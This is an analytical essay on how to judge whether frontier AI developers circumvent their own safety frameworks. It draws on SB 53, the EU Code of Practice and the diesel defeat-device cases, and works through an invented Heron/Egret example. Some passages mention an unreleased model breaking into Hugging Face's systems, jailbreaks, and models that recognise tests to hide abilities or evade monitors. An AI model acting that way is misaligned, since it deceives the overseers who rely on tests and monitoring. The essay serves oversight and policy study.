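# How to judge whether AI developers circumvent their own safety safeguards, and who should set and enforce the rules

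## What safeguards have AI developers promised, and how did the promises become binding?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, explain a laboratory procedure and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Laws usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and each company decides how to test its models, who may use them and when to release them.

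Since 2023, developers have also published their own safety rules, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and the protections they will add if they find them. At first these rules were only promises. California, New York and the European Union have since based legal requirements on them, so a developer that departs from its own rules may now also be breaking the law. Critics accuse several developers of having done so already. The developers tend to answer that the rule was ambiguous or did not apply to the model in question. Judging these disputes requires knowing what the developers promised.

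### The safeguards

A safeguard is any measure for stopping a model from causing serious harm. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorts safeguards by technique: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse, detecting misuse and stepping in, limiting access, and helping outsiders build defences. Where a safeguard sits matters more than its technique for judging a developer's conduct, because location largely determines whether anyone outside the company would notice if the safeguard were missing.

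Some safeguards are built into the released product. Anthropic's (2026) page on the history of its safety policy describes an October 2024 plan with four layers. Access controls fit the protections to the customer. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models, scan each request and answer as it appears and can cut the answer off. Slower monitoring then rechecks the traffic, and a response team patches newly found "jailbreaks", or ways to get a model past its restrictions. These layers supplement the model's own training to refuse, which is fragile. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples undid it. Anybody with an account can probe a released product, and many people do, so a developer that quietly removed one of these layers would run a fair risk of discovery.

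That is much less true of internal deployment, where a company uses its own model, often before releasing it and sometimes without ever releasing it. Staff let the model write code, run experiments and access internal systems, and there are no customers to notice if a protection is missing. The usual safeguards are to run the model in an isolated computing environment (a "sandbox"), limit what it can access, and monitor what it does.

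OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives unusually concrete figures for the monitoring. OpenAI published it in August, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Automated monitors now watch all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests in which models above a set level of capability use tools. Previously, the monitoring did not cover every training run that used tools. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If a critical security boundary seems to be at stake, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run, which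 gives any developer an ongoing incentive to monitor less.

Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can retrain it to stop refusing requests and run it without any of the product's safeguards. Anthropic's plans included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, making that access expire, and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. Outsiders can see almost none of this and mostly have to take the developer's word for it.

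### How a safety framework works

A safety framework ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. In its simplest form, it is a set of if-then rules: if a model has a particular dangerous capability, the developer will have specified safeguards in place before going further.

In a hypothetical example, a developer takes the rule for its model, Heron, from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote the draft as a template and warned that the safeguards in it may not be sufficient.

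The developer first identifies a danger and a plausible way the model could lead to it, called a threat model. Here the danger is cyberattacks. If a model could attack computer systems for no more than a human expert would charge, criminals could carry out many more attacks.

Next the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards, or a halt, become compulsory. In METR's template, a model reaches the threshold when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Under the template, before developing a model that strong, the developer must be able to prevent most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the developer must verify the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. The security requirement is awkward because it applies before the model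 exists, so the developer has to forecast what Heron will be able to do.

Under the template, the developer runs quick tests each time the effective computation behind the model doubles, after each later phase of training, and before new teams get access. Suppose that Heron solves 35% of the eight-hour challenges, well below the threshold, but the testers used the ordinary version, which refuses some of the tasks because they look like crimes. When they switch to a version that does not refuse and give it better tools, the figure rises to 55%, which means Heron was over the threshold all along. Drawing out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and a developer that does too little of it can pass its own test honestly and still be wrong about the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing versions with a negligible rate of refusals and to treating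 any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Heron's developer must now apply the safeguards and test them. It hires outsiders to try to get past the identity checks. They succeed, so the developer delays the release while it repairs the checks and assesses the remaining risk. Someone then decides whether to release the model and records the decision. At OpenAI, a Capabilities Report contains the test results, and a Safeguards Report explains how each route to harm is covered and what risk remains. The public sees a shorter account, usually in a system card. This is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to redact or summarise what it discloses, to protect its intellectual property or for safety.

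Applying these if-then commitments takes more judgment than their form suggests. The developer chooses the dangers, sets the thresholds and runs the tests. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not test scores alone, to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's framework has two levels of threshold. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at "Critical" needs them during development too. If a model reaches Critical hacking ability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might be at that level. It imposed stricter security on all work with Astra, kept a significant number of jobs paused until they could meet the new requirements, and let some training and testing that already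 met them go ahead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. The threshold did lead OpenAI to restrict its own work, but the halt ends when OpenAI specifies a standard that OpenAI itself judges to be good enough.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks, which helps show how typical Heron's is. All twelve contain safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the document. The provisions most likely to delay a developer or cost it money are missing most often. Nine frameworks set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven commit the company to full elicitation.

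### The main frameworks and who decides

Four frameworks come up in nearly every dispute: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. They cover similar dangers, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control, but they define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for instance, is meaningful help that lets a novice create a known biological threat, and people can easily disagree about what counts as "meaningful". Google DeepMind defines its "Critical Capability Levels" in similarly qualitative terms. xAI favors numerical thresholds, which are easier to check but may not measure the danger. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites an xAI rule from August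 2025 against deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. METR quotes xAI describing its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize".

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the reports and makes recommendations. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

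Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They approve a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers are creating the risk anyway. The Responsible Scaling Officer both helps make the decision and settles how to interpret the policy that governs it. About once a year, Anthropic has outside reviewers check whether it followed its main procedures, but they do not assess whether its conclusions were right.

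METR also lists Google and xAI as having accountability provisions. But the category covers many kinds of internal and external oversight, so inclusion does not show who at either company makes the final decision.

### From promise to legal duty

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's early policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, but the company dropped the unconditional form of that commitment in February 2026.

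Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish frameworks that define tiers of risk and attach safeguards to each tier, and to follow those frameworks. The frameworks became an international expectation but remained voluntary. By December 2025, METR had found published frameworks from twelve companies. xAI issued a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and according to Gallagher, it published a fuller version six months after its own deadline.

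Lawmakers then built on the companies' existing frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, as does the European Union's Code of Practice for the developers that sign it. Developers' legal duty is therefore largely to follow frameworks they wrote themselves.

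In May, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document separate from its Preparedness Framework. It is now OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the European code. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's practice and, by the company's account, includes measures that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Evidence that a developer departed from its best-known framework therefore does not by itself prove that it broke the law.

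### Why the companies wrote the rules, and what is wrong with that

Even critics of the developers grant that there was a respectable case for letting them set their own safeguards first. Gallagher, of The Midas Project, which tracks changes to and violations of AI companies' safety policies, accepts that the companies understood their systems best and that conventional regulation could not keep pace. She also reports the policy writer Dean Ball's view that SB 53 is arguably better for not prescribing standards, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to pick the right ones.

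AI companies revise their safety policies faster than legislatures revise laws. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. But the companies also have trouble keeping up with their own models. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update its framework before it had one. When Astra approached that level sixteen months later, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and described the framework for this as work in progress.

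Self-written rules are a problem because the company with the most to gain from a release also defines "safe enough" and measures whether it has met that standard. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, and his account does not prove misconduct, but it is good evidence of the incentive because he has little reason to invent it.

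In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged the risk to be minimal and lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic published the lapses itself. Still, the same company wrote the rule, missed the deadline, assessed how much that mattered and then relaxed the rule.

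## When does weakening or avoiding a safeguard count as circumvention?

Asking whether a developer broke its own rule is not enough to judge whether it circumvented a safeguard. Anthropic broke its own rule when it finished a round of tests three days late, but few people would call that circumvention, because the tests still took place. A developer can also follow every word of its framework and still leave out the protection the framework was meant to provide.

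No law or accepted standard appears to define circumvention by an AI developer. The most likely place for a definition is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice covering the most capable models. Its glossary defines "deception", "near miss" and "model elicitation", but not circumvention. The chapter lists safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" as one reason to leave a safety margin, but does not specify who might do it. Signatories also accept "purposive interpretation", which means reading each commitment in light of its aim of assessing and reducing risk. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, warns that developers may interpret provisions loosely "to circumvent safety requirements", but does not define the phrase.

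A definition has to come from the disputes themselves and from older fields of law. The one that fits them best is conduct by a developer that defeats what a safeguard is for, whether or not it breaks the wording of the rule. Circumvention in this sense differs from four things that people easily confuse with it:

- A breach is a failure to do what the wording requires, whatever the reason. Many circumventions are also breaches, but a test that runs three days late is usually only a breach.
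- In an honest error, the developer weakens a protection without realising it. A bug in the testing software might record successes as failures, for example.
- In an open amendment, the developer changes the rule publicly, with reasons, before the rule affects a decision. Under the Code of Practice, signatories must keep a changelog explaining how and why they changed their frameworks.
- In a justified exception, the developer sets a safeguard aside for a good reason and no further than the reason requires. Testers, for instance, need a version of the model that does not refuse their requests.

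A bug, an amendment or an exception can turn into circumvention, for example if the developer finds the bug and leaves it unfixed, times the amendment to suit a launch, or lets the exception run all year.

### The routes around a safeguard

Gallagher sorts developers' conduct into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. A finer division is more useful, because evasion covers several different kinds of conduct that require different evidence.

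The most direct route is for the developer to go ahead without a safeguard that the framework requires. This too is always a breach, and outsiders can often spot it if the safeguard belongs in a public product.

A developer can instead read the rule so narrowly that it does not apply. Frameworks leave plenty of room for this. Ayobami points to an earlier Meta framework in which the thresholds depended on whether a model gave "significant uplift" towards an attack or would "uniquely enable" one. In its dispute with critics over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended a narrow reading by saying that its own wording was ambiguous. Every rule has limits, and a developer that reads one narrowly may be right about where they lie. A narrow reading looks worse if the developer adopted it only once the rule had become burdensome, or if it means the rule applies to almost nothing.

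A developer can avoid running new tests by treating a new model as an old one. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory can skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The reference model must have gone through a full assessment or reached the market before the Code was published. This makes it harder to chain together many small upgrades, each compared only with the last. Gallagher suspects that Google relied on an older model's tests when it updated Gemini's "Deep Think" mode in February 2026. Google replied that those tests applied and that additional ones had confirmed the launch was safe.

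A company can avoid a rule that takes effect only on release by postponing the release, or never planning one, while using the model internally for its own research. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that harm can arise even if a model never becomes part of an external product. The Code of Practice requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, but a developer can generally leave the first full assessment until shortly before the model goes on the market.

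A developer can also rewrite the rule before it applies. If the old requirement is gone by the time the model is ready, the developer has not breached it, no matter how much protection the public has lost.

Besides weak testing, the remaining route is for a developer to misdescribe its compliance. A system card might list a monitor without saying that it covers only part of the traffic, or report a test score without saying that the model refused half the tasks. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Misdescription often conceals one of the other routes. A developer's honesty also matters most directly in law here, because SB 53 has an exception for false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

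### Weak testing

Weak testing can disable a whole framework of if-then rules, because the tests determine whether each rule's condition is met. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, requires safeguards when "our evaluations indicate" that a model would substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario. If Meta's evaluations were too weak to show this, the condition would not be met, and Meta could proceed without breaching the framework.

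A developer can weaken a test without falsifying any figure in the system card. It can give the model fewer attempts at each task, less computing power to reason with, or worse tools. It can test a version that refuses dangerous-looking requests, or leave its staff too little time to notice that a software fault has spoiled the results.

The number of attempts a test allows can, on its own, greatly change the result. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a hacking challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 10% for one attempt, 41% for five and 65% for ten. An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked can keep trying and may need only one success, so a test that allows a single attempt greatly understates the danger.

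Some under-elicitation is unavoidable, because testers could always try one more technique and better techniques often appear after a release. If every shortfall counted as circumvention, every developer would be guilty. Under-elicitation should instead be judged by how far the testing fell below a standard the developer could reasonably have met.

The European Commission's chapter requires signatories to use techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and to at least match what the relevant attackers could get out of the model. Testers should have suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods, so a developer that took 15 days would not automatically be in breach.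 When deciding whether the risk is acceptable, signatories must also leave a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation.

A developer's danger tests can also be compared with its own performance tests. If it gives its model the best tools and many attempts when measuring performance for the launch announcement, but basic tools and one attempt when measuring danger, it clearly knows how to get more out of the model than its danger tests do. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the cost of running dangerous tests in a secure environment, but the developer should have to provide it.

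### Four questions for any case

The same four questions apply to all of these routes:

1. What did the wording of the rule require?
2. What did the conduct do to the protection?
3. What did the developer know or intend?
4. Did the developer state a reason at the time, and was the conduct proportionate to it?

None of them works alone. If only the wording counts, Anthropic's three-day delay is a violation, while a developer that has made its tests ineffective may not have committed one. Developers also write most of the wording themselves, so if nothing else counted, their safest legal strategy would be to write a framework too vague to violate easily.

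Judging only by effect would count ordinary engineering as circumvention, along with the case of the team whose software bug was an honest mistake. A developer that loosens a filter because it keeps blocking biology students slightly reduces the protection against biological misuse, and most people would want it to be free to do that.

Intent is hard to prove because many people contribute to a release decision, few of them write down a reason that would look bad, and a developer can have a commercial motive while sincerely believing the model is safe. An intent test also rewards a developer for deliberately staying ignorant. The fourth question is too easy to satisfy on its own, since any company can produce a reason. The more important questions are whether the developer gave its reason before being challenged, and whether it could have met the same need with less damage to the protection.

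These questions suggest a workable rule, offered here as a proposal. A developer circumvents a safeguard if it substantially weakens the protection, knows or has good reason to know that it is doing so, and has no stated reason that justifies the loss of protection. Whether the conduct is also a breach depends on the safeguard's wording. The hardest choice is how much weight to give intention relative to effect, which European courts have spent years considering in cases about diesel cars.

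### What the diesel cases show

Governments approve car models based partly on a laboratory emissions test. A "defeat device" is a feature that undermines the emissions controls outside that test. The US Environmental Protection Agency had identified the need to ban such devices by 1972, and the European Union later adopted a very similar definition. Under the EU definition, a defeat device senses something such as temperature or speed "for the purpose of" adjusting the emissions controls, and makes them less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use.

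Volkswagen's device was the clearest kind of circumvention. Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, describes an engine calibrated to sense the test, perform superbly during it, then switch to a mode with much worse emissions control. According to AFP's *EU court finds against 'Dieselgate' car firms*, Volkswagen acknowledged in September 2015 that 11 million of its diesel vehicles had software for cheating on emissions. All four questions have the same answer here, so the case does little to show where circumvention begins.

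The harder cases concern software that responds to the weather. In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Volkswagen whose emissions controls worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. Outside that range, the software gradually reduced exhaust gas recirculation to zero, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose above the legal limit. The court reasoned that "normal use" means real driving in Europe, where cooler weather and higher roads are common. Because the software made the controls less effective in those conditions, the court held that it was a defeat device. It did not require proof that anyone had meant to cheat the test.

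Official approval did not make the software lawful either. Volkswagen had introduced the temperature window in an update to replace its earlier, prohibited software, and the German regulator had authorised the update, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control* (2022).

Four years later an English court read the same definition quite differently. Around 1.6 million claimants had sued several manufacturers over about 40 alleged devices, of which only about seven were said to recognise the test. The judge, Cockerill, said that on the claimants' reading, a device would be illegal even if it reduced exhaust recirculation by only a fraction of a percentage point, for a moment or two, at −10 °C. Almost every diesel car of the period would then have contained an illegal device. She said that some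 manufacturers' arguments came close to giving them "carte blanche" as long as the car passed the test.

According to the High Court's summary of its judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and be intended to make the emissions controls work better during it. Reduced effectiveness outside the test is not enough without that intention. A law firm's analysis, Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026), reports that Ford, Renault and Nissan won on every allegation, while Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis each lost on one device. The judge, Cockerill, declined to follow *GSMB Invest*, finding that it rested on a factual error and was flawed in its reasoning. In July, the claimants and some of the manufacturers were considering appeals.

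The English judgment suggests that the difference in strictness between the effect test and the intention test may be smaller than it appears. Cockerill also considered a broader definition, under which the court would have found more defeat devices, including some in each lead manufacturer's cars, but most of the allegations would still have failed. One reason was that the claimants often could not prove that a particular setting had made the controls less effective. Desktop analysis was usually insufficient, and no method for isolating the effect of a single setting was entirely satisfactory. Anyone trying to prove that a shorter test hid a model's abilities would face a similar problem.

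The English approach to intention is also less demanding than it sounds. The court asks whether the device "objectively operates" with the forbidden purpose, and a judge can often infer this from the design without a confession. Similarly, if an AI developer changes a testing procedure in a way that makes little sense except to produce a lower score, the change itself could be evidence of that purpose.

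### Exceptions and the burden of proof

Emissions law is more directly useful on exceptions. The EU rules permit a defeat device if it is needed to protect the engine and operate the vehicle safely, works only while the engine starts, or operates in conditions largely covered by the official tests. The US definition for heavy vehicles, in eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*, has similar exceptions, plus one for emergency vehicles.

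In *GSMB Invest*, the Court of Justice of the European Union read the engine-protection exception strictly. It applies only if the risk to the engine is immediate and creates a specific hazard on the road, and if no other technical solution was available when the car was approved. Expensive research, extra maintenance and foreseeable wear are not sufficient reasons. Even a device that meets a real need is illegal if it operates for most of the year under normal conditions, because the exception would then apply more often than the rule.

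Most of this transfers well to AI. If a developer switches off monitoring because it interferes with an urgent repair, one could ask whether the problem was immediate, whether a less drastic fix existed, and how many hours the monitoring stayed off. Cost needs more care, since the European court could dismiss it partly because legislators had already considered manufacturers' costs when they set the emission limits. Nobody has done that for most AI safeguards, so a developer may have a fair argument that a particular test costs more than it is worth. It should make that argument when it writes the rule, before the rule becomes inconvenient.

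US law also requires manufacturers to disclose more. ICCT (2016), a briefing on defeat devices, explains that manufacturers must disclose every auxiliary device that affects emissions control, including those they consider lawful. They therefore cannot decide privately that a device does not count. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also required a detailed justification for each device that made the controls less effective. For heavy vehicles, eCFR lets the regulator test outside the official driving cycle when it suspects a defeat device, and the manufacturer must then show that there isn't one. In the English case, by contrast, the claimants had to prove the reduction in effectiveness, and the manufacturers had to prove only that an exception applied.

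An AI equivalent would require a developer to list and explain every reduction in testing or monitoring since its previous model, including those it considered unimportant. That would avoid many arguments about hidden motives. It would also create a lot of paperwork, and a developer could hide an important change among many trivial ones.

### Why an AI model is not like a car

The comparison does not hold for the test itself. Every diesel car in these cases took the same official test, a fixed laboratory sequence of four urban driving cycles and one faster one. Cockerill describes it as a rough proxy for normal driving, and the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that it did not reproduce real conditions. But the test was public, and the manufacturer could not change it. An investigator could compare the car's behaviour in the test with its behaviour on the road.

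Frontier models have no such test. The developer usually chooses the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the passing score. It can therefore make the test easier to pass without changing the model, whereas Volkswagen had to build a car that could recognise somebody else's test. The English definition of a defeat device would not cover this, because nothing in the product senses anything.

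The nearest technical equivalent to Volkswagen's software is a model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves better, or hides an ability, during the test. Models may learn to do this without anyone at the company intending it. In that case, the developer's responsibility depends on what it knew and how it responded. A developer that saw clear signs of this behaviour and still relied on the test results would be much closer to Volkswagen than one that had no warning.

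"Normal use" is also a poor guide for AI safeguards. Cars that pollute in cool weather do their damage over millions of ordinary journeys. The most serious dangers from a frontier model may come from a few determined attackers, and a safeguard that works in 99.9% of conversations could still fail against them, so signatories to the Code of Practice have to match the abilities of likely attackers in their tests. Exhaust gas is also easier to measure than AI risk. EU law sets numerical limits for nitrogen oxides, while many AI thresholds are qualitative.

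### Digital markets and tax

Two other fields of law deal with conduct that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose, and neither relies on an official test.

Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which applies to very large online platforms, forbids a company from splitting up its services to stay below the size thresholds that bring it under the Act. It also forbids a "gatekeeper", a platform already under the Act, from "any behaviour that undermines effective compliance" with its main obligations, whether contractual, commercial, technical or otherwise. A gatekeeper must not make it unduly difficult for people to use their rights under the Act, for instance by presenting choices in a biased way. If a gatekeeper circumvents its obligations, the European Commission can open proceedings and specify what the gatekeeper must do.

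The rule against splitting could also apply to AI, where a developer might divide up a training project so that no single model seemed to exceed a legal threshold for computation. The broader prohibition would cover many narrow readings of a developer's obligations, and it does not expressly require proof of intent. But it protects obligations that legislators wrote in some detail. An AI developer that wrote itself an undemanding framework could comply with it fully and effectively without breaching a rule like Article 13. Platforms also have business customers who notice sham compliance and have money at stake, while no comparable group has that stake in a safeguard on an internal model.

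Tax law has long dealt with people who follow the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose. Article 6 of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive, adopted in 2016, requires member states to ignore an arrangement when they calculate a company's tax if it meets three conditions. Obtaining a tax advantage must have been a main purpose of the arrangement, the advantage must defeat the object or purpose of the tax law, and the arrangement must not be genuine, meaning that it lacks "valid commercial reasons which reflect economic reality". These conditions correspond closely to the questions about intention, effect and justification. The tax advantage need only be "one of the main purposes", so a company cannot escape the rule by showing that it also had a respectable motive.

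The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, sets a higher bar for finding abuse. It applies only to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax rules. If reasonable people could disagree about whether the conduct was acceptable, the rule does not apply. The tax authority has to prove abuse, and the court must take into account the opinion of an independent advisory panel. A similar standard for AI would protect developers that made defensible judgments in a young science, but it might also protect almost every other developer, because experts still disagree about what good testing looks like.

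Tax authorities have two advantages that an AI regulator would lack. They can judge a scheme against the purpose that a legislature set, while the purpose of a company's framework is largely whatever the company wrote in it. They can also undo most of the damage by disregarding the scheme and charging the tax, while an AI regulator could not recall a model's weights once people have copied them.

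### A worked example

The invented developer of Heron has nearly finished its next model, Egret. Its framework still requires identity checks on customers once a model solves half of the eight-hour hacking challenges. In the framework, the developer promises "thorough" testing but doesn't say how much. The team spent 20 business days testing Heron and gave it ten attempts at each challenge, counting a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

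Two weeks before the decision on Egret, managers halve the testing effort to ten days and five attempts. They have seen a small pilot in which the score was still climbing steeply at five attempts. They record no reason for the change, but the launch date has just moved forward. Egret solves 41% of the challenges, and the company releases it without identity checks. If Egret has the one-in-ten chance of success per attempt described earlier, ten attempts would have produced a score of about 65%.

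The company can argue that ten days of testing was "thorough", since the word is vague. But cutting the test severely weakened the protection, because the identity checks would have come into force after the usual test and did not. The managers had seen the pilot, so they had good reason to expect this. An earlier launch might explain the cut, but nobody gave that reason, and the company could have delayed the release or applied the identity checks anyway. This is circumvention, even though a breach of the framework would be hard to prove.

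Changing one fact at a time changes the verdict:

| Changed fact | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The framework promises ten attempts per challenge. | Circumvention and breach | The company has also broken the wording. |
| New tools draw out as much in five attempts as the old ones did in ten. | Neither | The company spent less effort but lost no protection. |
| There was no pilot, and earlier models' scores had levelled off after three attempts. | Honest error | The team had a sensible basis for expecting five attempts to be enough. It must retest if it learns otherwise. |
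| Half the testing computers failed. The company recorded this before seeing any results and lowered the threshold to 30% to compensate. | Justified exception | Egret's 41% now brings in the identity checks, so the protection survives. |
| The company announced the smaller test six months earlier, published the pilot and invited objections. | Open amendment, perhaps a bad one | Outsiders could judge the change before a release depended on it. |
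| The system card describes the testing as "the same as for Heron". | Circumvention and misdescription | The company has also misled anyone relying on the card. |

Suppose the company later runs the full test and Egret scores only 45%, so the identity checks would never have applied. The verdict is then less clear, since judged strictly by effects, the company defeated nothing. But this is still better classed as circumvention, because the test was meant to give warning, and the managers removed much of that warning without knowing whether they would need it. Someone who disconnects a smoke alarm has defeated a safeguard even if the house never catches fire. A regulator might reasonably impose a smaller penalty, though, because no dangerous ability went unprotected.

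Deliberate ignorance is an even harder case. Suppose a manager, fearing what the pilot would find, told the team not to run it. The managers could then say truthfully that they did not know the shorter test would hide anything. This is still circumvention if avoiding the knowledge counts as having it, as it should. But to outsiders it looks just like the honest error in the table, because the score and the system card are the same and the only difference may be one instruction inside the company.

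## What do current laws require of a developer's own safety rules?

Egret's developer made its promises in a document it wrote itself, and most American law on frontier models would judge it by that document. A legislature can set a minimum level of safety for every developer, or it can let developers write their own rules and penalise those that break them. California's SB 53 mostly does the latter. The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum in very general terms, and developers can sign a detailed code to show that they meet it. The difference matters for circumvention because a law that enforces a company's own rules is no stricter than those rules.

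### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies in full to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains the main duties. A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights and the response to incidents.

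The verb "approaches" requires little, since the developer has to describe its thresholds but the statute does not set them. Legislators knew this when they voted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for them, says that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and calls on developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer would break the law by leaving one of the ten subjects out of its framework, but probably not by covering all ten weakly.

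Two of the subjects that SB 53 requires a framework to cover concern internal deployment. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one "extensively internally". It must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". That phrase refers to a model that evades its monitors, and SB 53 has no equivalent for a developer that switches them off. The law therefore applies to that conduct only if the developer promised the monitoring in its framework or misdescribed it.

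Large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Cal OES collects the summaries through a confidential portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public cannot obtain them, because the act exempts them from California's public records law.

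A developer must publish a separate transparency report when it deploys a model. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card can serve as this report. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, but doesn't include giving someone access mainly for development or evaluation. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it only uses internally.

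The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute sets no standard for the justification.

### Honest mistakes and false statements

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim is not protected.

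The exception covers only the subdivision on false statements, not the conduct itself. The penalty clause, in AGORA's archive copy of the whole act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists failure to comply with the developer's own framework as a separate violation and provides no defence for good faith, reasonable effort or trivial breaches. The committee's analysis supports this reading, because it describes the exception as a limit on the ban on false statements and mentions no other exception.

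Suppose Egret's framework had promised ten attempts at each hacking challenge, but a software fault cut the number to five and the system card reported ten because no one noticed. If the staff had checked their software with reasonable care, the exception would excuse the false figure, but the company would still have failed to comply with its framework. On the text alone, an honest error can be a violation. A company can also commit a violation by finishing a round of tests three days after a deadline in the framework it published under SB 53.

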